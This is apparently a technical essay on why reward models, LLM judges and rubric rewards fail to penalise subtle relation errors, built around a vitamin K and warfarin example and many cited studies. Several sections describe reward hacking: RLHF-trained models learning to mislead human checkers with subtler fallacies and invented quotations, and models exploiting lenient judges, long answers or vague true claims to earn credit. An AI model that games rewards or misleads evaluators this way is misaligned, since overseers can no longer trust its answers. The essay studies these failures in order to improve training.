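### From choices to scores

Most reward models turn people's choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard version. Let *d* be the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B. The chance that people prefer A is then the logistic function of *d*:

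*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*))

When the two rewards are equal, *P* is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. *P* depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it.

In training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a share *p* of people prefer A, the best fit makes *P* equal to *p*, which gives

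*d* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose people prefer the correct answer, "vitamin K counteracts warfarin", to an entity error 95% of the time, but to the near miss, "vitamin K strengthens warfarin", only 55% of the time. The fitted reward gaps are ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, for the entity error and ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, for the near miss. If the correct answer scores 0, the entity error scores about −2.94 and the near miss about −0.20.

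If confident wording added 0.5 to any answer's score, a confident near miss would outscore a plainly worded correct answer by 0.30, but a confident entity error would still score 2.44 below that correct answer.

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests for this kind of reversal. GPT-4o wrote the right answers and the subtly wrong ones, each in concise, detailed and formatted versions. In the hard part of the test, which *Patterning in Practice* (2026) still uses, the wrong answer always has the more elaborate style. A reward model passes only if it lowers the wrong answer's score for the error by more than it raises it for the style.

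The tone of a single word may also affect the score. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that words with positive associations got higher rewards. The prompt asked for the "greatest thing ever", so positive words were suitable answers. But if the same pattern holds for factual questions, "strengthens" could score slightly higher than "weakens" regardless of which is true.

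The 55% is an invented figure, and it isn't established that people overlook wrong relations more often than wrong names. The two gaps also depend on the reward model being able to tell the answers apart. If it processes "counteracts" and "strengthens" almost identically, it will give the two answers nearly the same score even when the people choosing catch every error, so better labels won't fix the problem.

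### Why more labels of the same kind don't help

People also make random mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong answer. If they prefer the correct answer to either kind of error 95% of the time, but such mistakes reverse a random 15% of their choices, the correct answer wins 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05, or 81.5%, of the recorded comparisons.

| What happens | Gap to the entity error | Gap to the near miss |
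|---|---|---|
| People usually catch both errors | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Slips also reverse 15% of choices | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| People often overlook the wrong relation | 2.94 | 0.20 |

Random grading mistakes shrink the correct answer's lead over the near miss and its lead over the entity error equally, so both wrong answers stay equally far behind. If graders tend to overlook the same role errors, only the lead over the near miss shrinks.

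More labels make the estimate of that gap more precise without making it larger. After 100 comparisons, the correct answer will probably have won between 45% and 65% of them. After 10,000, it will have won between 54% and 56%, and the fitted gap will be close to 0.20.

Asking more people about each pair can help, but only if their mistakes are independent. If each person independently has a 55% chance of choosing correctly, the majority of 101 people will be right about 84% of the time. Suppose instead that 10% of people notice the wrong relation and everyone else picks the more fluent answer. If the near miss is more fluent in half the pairs, the correct answer gets 10% of the votes in those pairs and all the votes in the others, so its average share is still 55%. The majority then picks the near miss in half the pairs, however many people vote, and the reward model learns to reward fluency.

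Developers could fix this with different labels, either by showing people the right relation before they choose or by adding pairs that differ only in the relation. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) does something similar for models that score individual steps of reasoning. Its 20,000 training examples contain planted errors of known types, including steps that apply a logical rule in the wrong direction.

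### The Korean matched pairs

Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, compared model judges and reward models on planted factual errors. They began with 106 answers to questions about Korea that human raters had scored above 4 out of 5, and dropped 18 that didn't suit the test, such as made-up stories. One person planted false information in the other 88 by changing a word, a sentence or a paragraph. Three reviewers then checked whether each altered passage was true.

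The researchers kept only the 54 answers whose errors all three reviewers recognised. They dropped the other 34, more than a third of the total, so the test leaves out the errors that people find hardest to see.

They first showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet one altered answer at a time and checked whether the judges' comments mentioned the error.

| Size of the change | Answers | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
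|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Paragraph | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| All | 54 | 9 | 9 |

The judges missed almost all of the one-word changes, even though their prompt included a reference answer. These were long answers to open questions, so the reference may not have contained the fact that was changed.

Next, the researchers paired each altered answer with its original. They also tested two reward models, which scored both versions. The last column shows how the same four graders did on 818 ordinary pairs, in which people had rated one answer above 3 and the other at 2 or below.

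| Grader | Chose the true version | Chose the better answer in ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.5% (37 of 54) | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% (36 of 54) | 87.8% |
| OffsetBias (reward model) | 42.6% (23 of 54) | 89.1% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 38.9% (21 of 54) | 90.2% |

FsfairX was the best of the four on ordinary pairs and the worst on planted errors, where it got 38.9% right. Random guessing on 54 pairs would usually get between 20 and 34 right, so its score doesn't show that it favours false statements. Both reward models' results are consistent with guessing, while both judges did better.

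The judges' choices were less well founded than their accuracy suggests. GPT-4o named the actual error in only 26 pairs and Claude in 32, so some of their correct choices must have had other causes. GPT-4o also invented reasons for preferring one version in 13 pairs, and Claude did so in 16.

Some of the planted errors are near misses by the definition used here. One answer swaps the features of Korean and French gardens throughout, and another credits two works of Korean fiction to each other's writers. Other errors are not near misses, such as moving the start of Japanese colonial rule from 1910 to 1110. Son and colleagues didn't report results by type of error, and the test is small, in one language and limited to models from 2024 or earlier. The reward models had also trained only on English data. I'd treat the result as a record of how older models performed and a reason to run the test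 again on current ones.

In the same study, Son and colleagues gave four reward models pairs of worked solutions to very hard science questions, one correct and one incorrect. Across both languages, the reward models chose the correct solution only 9% to 34% of the time. Son and colleagues suggest that the models were too small for such questions, but a model choosing at random should be right about half the time. Something else about the wrong solutions must have raised their scores, and the researchers don't identify it.

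### Errors that models make by themselves

Malik and colleagues got a more favourable result. In their factuality test, a reward model scores one accurate and three inaccurate answers to a real user's question. It has to give the accurate answer the highest score, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Some of the inaccurate answers contain mistakes that models made unprompted, and others come from models instructed to include subtle errors.

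The test was hardest when all the wrong answers were natural errors. Malik and colleagues took this as a sign that reward models are good at detecting errors made on request. The best conventional reward model in their main results, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, scored 84.6%. Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7% as a judge and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.5%, so reward models didn't generally score below judges on this test.

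The two studies introduced errors differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Son and colleagues' annotator changed only part of a good answer. Malik and colleagues' models wrote entire answers, which could differ from the accurate one in many ways besides the error. For example, one false answer about cricket describes a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes, and a reward model might score that answer low just because the phrase sounds odd, a clue that a swapped verb doesn't give.

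RewardBench 2 may also contain few of the hardest near misses. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer from each set of four. The two models disagreed in roughly 30% of cases, which the researchers discarded. This step would probably remove a near miss that only one model mistook for accurate, and a near miss that both mistook for accurate could end up labeled as the accurate answer.

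Some of the labels in the factuality test are wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 20 suspicious items from it and judged about half to be mislabeled. In these, the answer labeled accurate avoided the question, made something up or ignored the requested format. Because the audit chose suspicious items, the share of wrong labels in the whole test is probably much lower.

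Malik and colleagues also found that the source of the labels affects which errors a reward model catches. They trained reward models from five smaller base models on two collections of preferences, Tulu and Skywork. With every base model, Tulu gave factuality scores 8 to 13 points higher, while Skywork was better for recognising answers that stayed on topic. Tulu has more than three times as many pairs, which may explain part of its lead on facts but can't explain why it did worse on staying on topic.

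### Newer tests

In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) built 7,200 matched pairs of long answers. They inserted false or harmful statements into one copy of each answer and correct, harmless counterparts at the same places in the other. The rest of the text stays the same, which avoids the main weakness of using whole answers written to be wrong.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge and one conventional reward model, from Skywork. The reward model did better when the error came towards the end of the answer, and answer length made little difference. GPT-4o did worse on longer answers and when the error was in the middle. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two answers in a training pair often differ mainly in their later parts, so reward models learn to focus on those parts. If so, this reward model is less likely to catch the error in a long answer that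 opens with "vitamin K strengthens warfarin".

They didn't sort the false statements by type. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) sorts errors by type, but only in formal mathematical proofs. When general models scored the proofs one at a time, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 52% of the time on proofs with a minimal change and 60% to 78% of the time on the four other kinds of error. On minimal changes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 42% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 40% of the time. This suggests that even strong models have trouble catching small edits, but a small edit to a proof doesn't necessarily change a relation. Neither test shows whether reward models give near misses higher scores than entity errors.

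### Scores that leave out the question or the relation

Some answers are wrong only in relation to their question. A model might be asked what happens to the INR when a patient on warfarin eats *less* vitamin K, and reply, "It falls, because vitamin K helps blood to clot." That would be a good answer to a question about eating *more* vitamin K. A reward model can catch the error only if its score depends on the question as well as the answer.

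*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics by deleting the question and keeping the worked solution. The reward models were trained on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, so these models estimate the chance that a solution is right instead of using the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers generated several solutions to each problem and had the reward model pick one. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across four problem sets.

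| What the reward model saw | Skywork 1.5B, picking from 16 solutions | Llama 3.1 8B, picking from 8 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model, one solution | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

Xu, Dong and colleagues conclude that these models mainly check whether a solution is consistent, and that the question matters little. The Skywork results fit that conclusion, although using the model to pick solutions gained only 2.1 points even with the question included. The Llama results fit less well, because removing the question cost that reward model 3.0 of its 10.4-point gain.

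A mismatched question hurt results more than a missing one and eliminated the Llama model's entire gain. Changing the numbers in the question also moved the Skywork model's scores more than deleting the question did. The reward models therefore use the question when it is present. A worked solution usually repeats the question's numbers, so a model can partly reconstruct a missing question and detect a mismatched one.

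The answer about the INR gives a reward model much less evidence of the mismatch, because it doesn't repeat the word "less" and reads well by itself. A model that mostly checks for consistency could score it as highly as a correct answer. A reward model might still detect the mismatch, as it detects changed numbers, but Xu, Dong and colleagues didn't test single words of this kind. Their results are less relevant to "vitamin K strengthens warfarin", which is false whatever the question.

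*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind of reward, CorVer, which is used to train models on factual answers and takes little compute. A small model extracts a subject, a relation and an object from each sentence. CorVer then discards the relation and counts how often the subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. A sentence gets −0.2 if the pair never appears together and +0.1 if it appears at least 20 times.

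"Vitamin K counteracts warfarin" and "vitamin K strengthens warfarin" therefore get the same reward from CorVer's count. Naming an unrelated vitamin instead would probably get less, because Wikipedia is less likely to mention it together with warfarin. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that familiar pairs can occur in false claims. When they checked 700 sentences by hand, 81% of those with at least 20 matches were correct, compared with 24% of those with none. The other 19% of sentences with frequent pairs would have received the top reward despite being false, though they didn't record how many of these had a wrong relation.

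Fan and colleagues combine the count with a separate reward that checks the final answer against a list of accepted answers. This combination raised accuracy on every factual test they ran. But the check matches strings, so if the question asks for a name, it can't correct a false relation in the reasoning that leads to the name.

### Why accuracy can hide a shrinking gap

Developers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of new answer pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Wu (2026) found in *Aligning to Illusions* that this accuracy can stay almost the same while the gaps between the two answers' scores shrink.

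Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of about 160,000 choices between chatbot replies, after reversing some of the choices at random. With DeBERTa, a small model, reversing 10% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies fell much faster, and had halved when 16.3% of the choices were reversed. With the larger Gemma-2-2B, the gap halved at 32.6%.

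Pairwise accuracy counts only which answer scores higher. In the example of random slips, the gap between the two scores fell from 2.94 to 1.48, but the correct answer still scored higher. A near miss with a gap of 0.20 counts as a success, just like an entity error with a gap of 2.94.

Which choices are wrong matters as much as how many are wrong. When Wu reversed the choices in the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, both reward models lost nearly all their ability to separate better answers from worse ones, but they kept most of it when Wu reversed the 30% with the largest gaps. A correct answer and a near miss probably form a close pair, so mistakes about them could be among the more damaging. But Wu reversed every choice in the close group, which is much harsher than people choosing almost at random.

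A reward model trained with half of the choices reversed, so that they contained no information about quality, still tended to give longer answers higher scores. When it picked the best of up to 64 answers, its picks were no better than random ones, although the scores it gave them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

Wu also tested how firmly people hold the preferences they record. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot replies and then explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page asking for an explanation presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice the switch 91% of the time, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

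One pair of replies answered why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose the reply that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The experiment suggests that many recorded choices reflect weak preferences, but it doesn't measure how often people miss an error while comparing answers, because the two replies were no longer side by side. Participants agreed with the choices already recorded in HH-RLHF only 56.1% of the time. That makes a 55% preference for the correct answer over a near miss seem less implausible, though the figure isn't an accuracy rate for factual questions, since the HH-RLHF choices concern helpfulness and harmlessness and are themselves unreliable.

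A developer can check for this problem by scoring the matched pairs described earlier for testing judges and reporting the average score gap for each type of edit. Reward models use different scales, so these gaps are only comparable within one model. If adding a relation error changes the score no more than a harmless rewording does, the reward model can't reliably separate near misses from correct answers, even if its pairwise accuracy is high.

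## What a model learns when near misses are rewarded

RLHF turns gaps between rewards into differences in how often a model gives each answer. As Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, write it, the usual objective is the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability of answer *y* before training, π(*y*) its probability afterwards and *r*(*y*) its reward. For a single question, training then tries to maximise the sum over all answers of

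π(*y*) × [*r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))].

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so the bracket has the same value for every answer. Solving for π(*y*) gives

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β).

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A large β keeps the model close to its starting probabilities.

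Suppose a model starts with 50% correct answers, 25% near misses and 25% entity errors. In the Bradley-Terry example, in which people preferred the correct answer to the near miss only 55% of the time, the rewards are 0 for the correct answer, −0.20 for the near miss and −2.94 for the entity error. With β = 1, the three multipliers are 1, 0.82 and 0.05, and the shares become 69.7%, 28.5% and 1.8%.

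Accuracy has risen by almost 20 points, but near misses are also more common than before and now make up 94% of the remaining errors, up from half. Near misses score below correct answers but far above entity errors, so as entity errors become less likely, the probability they lose goes to both correct answers and near misses. If people had caught each kind of error 95% of the time, accuracy would have reached 95%.

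| Situation | β | Correct | Near miss | Entity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| People prefer the correct answer to the near miss 55% of the time | 1 | 69.7% | 28.5% | 1.8% |
| They prefer it 80% of the time | 1 | 86.9% | 10.9% | 2.3% |
| 55%, with a weaker drift penalty | 0.1 | 93.7% | 6.3% | under 0.1% |
| 55%, but confident wording adds 0.5 to the near miss | 1 | 58.8% | 39.7% | 1.5% |
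| The same, with a weaker drift penalty | 0.1 | 9.1% | 90.9% | under 0.1% |

With β = 1, near misses become more common if people prefer the correct answer less than about 59% of the time. When the penalty is weak, the result depends mostly on which answer scores higher. A lead of only 0.20 for the correct answer then removes most near misses, but if confident wording puts the near miss ahead by 0.30, the model gives it almost every time.

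A judge that accepts every near miss rewards near misses as much as correct answers. Training then leaves the ratio of near misses to correct answers unchanged, so a third of this model's answers are still near misses even after training has removed every entity error.

The formula gives the result of unlimited training on one question, assuming the model can move probability freely between its answers. Real training stops earlier and covers many questions, so what a model learns from one question affects its answers to others. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group of sampled answers, which changes the gaps between rewards. The example leaves out "I don't know", which a real model might learn to say instead of any of the three answers.

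### Training on people's approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another small model wrote code. The three rewards were a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences, and a program that ran only the two easiest tests of the code.

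People then checked answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer to a reading question and ten for each program. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
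| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

Some of the misleading arguments resembled near misses. Before training, the model often argued for wrong answers with obvious causal fallacies, which people recognised, but after training the fallacies were subtler. Wen and colleagues described examples of these subtler fallacies but did not count them. Other arguments misled people with invented quotations or statistics.

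Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The code cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) to a few hundred. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. Wen and colleagues told them the omission was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either.

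Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the story text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. They accept that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead.

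This criticism means that Wen and colleagues' numbers are a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, but the situation it describes closely matches the worked example. Without the story, a reward model can score only how convincing an argument sounds, so it gives right and wrong answers similar rewards, and training does little to favour the right ones. Adding the story lets the reward model tell them apart. A reward model that has learned that vitamin K and warfarin interact, but not in which direction, similarly lacks the information it needs to separate right answers from wrong ones.

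Some evidence also supports the bonus for confident wording. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models answer in an authoritative or a cautious tone and asked crowdworkers to mark errors. They then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the authoritative answers. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the cautious answers contained fewer.

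Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, was also more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models differed in more than their training. They also didn't separate wrong relations from other factual errors, so their results support the idea that confident errors in general get higher ratings.

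### Training on a judge's verdicts

When a judge supplies the reward, some of its false acceptances do more damage than others. Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often a checker errs matters less than whether the model can learn to cause the error. In one study they review, researchers reversed the rewards on a random 40% of maths questions, and the model still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But when a model can learn a way of writing that makes the checker accept wrong answers, its progress can stall or collapse, even if the checker rarely made that mistake at first.

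Near misses don't clearly belong to either group. An answer that reverses the effect of vitamin K may fool a judge on one question, but it doesn't teach the model an error it can reuse on the next. A study of programming tests that accepted some wrong programs may be a better comparison. The tests inflated the training reward, but accuracy on new problems didn't fall, and wrongly accepted programs didn't become more common over 800 training steps. A habit of naming the expected things and confidently asserting some relation between them could still carry over from question to question.

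A judge may also make the same mistakes as the model. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's wrong answers. Replacing 10% of them lowered accuracy across five maths tests by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points. Correcting the references was the only remedy that worked, which is another reason to have a person check the relation in each reference.

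In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked lenient judging during training. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which was cheap and fairly lenient, or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they counted how many of the rubric criteria the judge had newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models.

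| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the lenient judge, most of the answers the model was gaining credit for by the end were wrong, according to the panel. The panel members are also language models, so they may miss some of the same errors as the judge.

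In 21% of the wrongly credited cases, the judge checked only whether the answer was on the right topic, not whether it made the precise claim. Such a judge would accept "vitamin K strengthens warfarin" for a criterion that requires the answer to say vitamin K weakens it. It would also accept the vague answer that the two interact, so the 21% isn't a count of near misses.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that the mix of judging mistakes hardly changed during training. This doesn't test the worked example's prediction that near misses will become a larger share of errors, because the researchers looked only at answers that the judge had wrongly credited and grouped them by how the judge went wrong. Neither they nor Wen, Hosking and their colleagues counted relation errors before and after training.

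Problems remained even with a more accurate judge. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, when the panel compared answers without a rubric, it preferred those from before training on 78.4% of prompts. After training, completeness was 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness was 0.85 points lower. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9% to errors it should avoid. A model trained on such a rubric earns points for mentioning vitamin K and usually loses few for getting its effect backwards.

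*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar way to watch for the problem. Every 20 training steps, a second, stronger judge from another model family grades the same answers, and the paper tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. A developer worried about near misses could track this share separately for criteria that state a relation.

A stricter checker can reject correct answers, which slows learning because the model gets no reward for answers it should repeat. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied correct maths answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Rechecking the rejected answers with a small language model raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step, though the small model's false acceptance rate is unknown.

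### Rubrics that depend on the relation

A cap or failure clause can stop a near miss from earning points elsewhere in a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested several such rubrics by training Qwen3-4B on medical questions. The table gives two scores for each trained model. Coverage measures how well the model's answers meet a detailed checklist for each case, which is similar to the rubrics used in training. Appropriateness measures how well they meet separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether the answer clearly tells a patient to seek emergency care.

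| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One group for the whole rubric | 36.9 | 33.5 |

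Rewarding the sum of separate criteria taught the model to write answers four times as long, which covered more of the checklist but often buried or missed the main decision. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The failure clauses added only 2.3 points, about as much as repeated training runs differed from each other, so the benefit may be small. None of these rewards restored the model's appropriateness to its level before training.

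Partial credit within a group did about as well as all-or-nothing credit. Putting the entire rubric into one group made the training signal sparse. The model wrote a set of eight answers to each question, and in about two thirds of the sets, every answer got the same reward. GRPO trains the model by comparing the rewards within a set, so the model learned nothing from those sets. A strict rule on near misses can have the same effect on hard questions, where all eight answers may get the relation wrong.

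Another option is to reduce credit instead of removing it. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets one criterion depend on another. By default, the dependent criterion keeps 20% of its credit if an answer fails a strong prerequisite. In the two-point warfarin rubric, the credit for naming vitamin K could depend on getting the effect right. The near miss would then score 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 instead of 0.5.

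The vague answer would also drop to 0.1, because it doesn't state the effect. The method would therefore need an additional penalty for stating the effect wrongly. Otherwise, it would reward guessing the direction more than giving an honest vague answer.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.4 over three tests of medical, writing and legal answers after training with ordinary addition, 64.0 when a failed prerequisite removed all the dependent credit, and 72.6 when it only reduced that credit. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order. This seems to conflict with the success of all-or-nothing groups in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. One possible reason is that Lv and colleagues combined separate verdicts by formula, so one mistaken verdict could remove credit for several criteria, whereas the judge in the other study gave each whole group one verdict. The two studies also used different tests. Neither used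 a prerequisite or a failure clause specifically for wrong relations, so how well a relation cap works in training is still unknown.

### Rewarding claims or whole answers

A reward can also check an answer's facts against documents. One method splits the answer into claims and rewards the share that the documents support. A ten-claim answer that reverses one relation still scores 0.9 if the other nine claims are supported. Chen, Asai and colleagues proposed an alternative called binary retrieval-augmented reward, which retrieves web documents related to the question and has a language model look for contradictions between them and the whole answer. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any, so a near miss scores 0 when the model catches the error.

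They compared both rewards with two other training methods on Qwen3-8B. One used a judge's rating of general quality from 0 to 10. The other was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Quality of chat answers (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
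| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| General quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training on the general rating made long answers slightly less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on the ten-point scale, so a model trained on that score would get almost no reward for learning the fact. The same problem arises when a correct answer scores only slightly higher than a near miss.

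Checking each claim reduced errors but made the answers less useful. The model could raise its score with true statements that were irrelevant or too general to be wrong. A model could avoid near misses in the same way, by saying only that vitamin K and warfarin interact.

The all-or-nothing reward has drawbacks too. Because it gives "I don't know" a 1 as well, the model learned to abstain on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a trivia test. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but it answered a somewhat smaller share of all questions correctly. In biographies, the average number of claims dropped from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). When the drift penalty was too weak, the model wrote very short answers that said little. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell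 by more than 10%.

These results favour all-or-nothing rewards for factual answers, although the rewards compared differed in more than their scoring scale. The per-claim reward required evidence for every claim, while the all-or-nothing reward only penalised contradictions. Using the same language model to rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10 worked less well, because the model being trained learned to exploit the judge's preference for certain styles. Partial credit did not cause similar harm in the medical rubric study, so its effect may depend on whether a model can earn it without fixing the main error.

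The all-or-nothing reward can still miss a wrong relation. If the retrieved documents don't mention how vitamin K affects warfarin, they can't contradict the near miss, so it receives the full reward of 1. Chen, Asai and colleagues didn't sort errors by type, so the drop in false claims doesn't show how many wrong relations the training removed.

### Near misses as rejected answers

Developers can also add near misses to the preference data, each paired with a correct answer that someone has checked. Suppose the correct answer wins 55% of the original comparisons, and a developer adds an equal number of checked pairs in which it always wins. It then wins 77.5% of all comparisons. If the reward model fits that rate, the reward gap grows from 0.20 to 1.24, and in the worked example near misses fall to about 12% of answers instead of rising to 28.5%.

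The DPO result is the closest evidence that training on factual pairs helps, but it is only partly encouraging. DPO lowered false claims in long answers by 8.5 percentage points and wrong short answers by 3.4, much less than either factual reward did. Chen, Asai and colleagues also built each pair from the two sampled answers that differed most in factual accuracy. A near miss and its correction would differ in only one fact, which would make the pair harder to label but leave fewer other differences for the model to learn from.

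Their pairs also came from the model before training. Preferred answers could still contain errors, and the set didn't change as the model began to make different mistakes. A developer who adds near misses would have the same problem unless someone collected and checked new ones during training. That extra work is the main drawback of this remedy. The pairs also need to include questions where "strengthens" is the right verb. Otherwise, the model could learn to prefer "counteracts" regardless of the drug.
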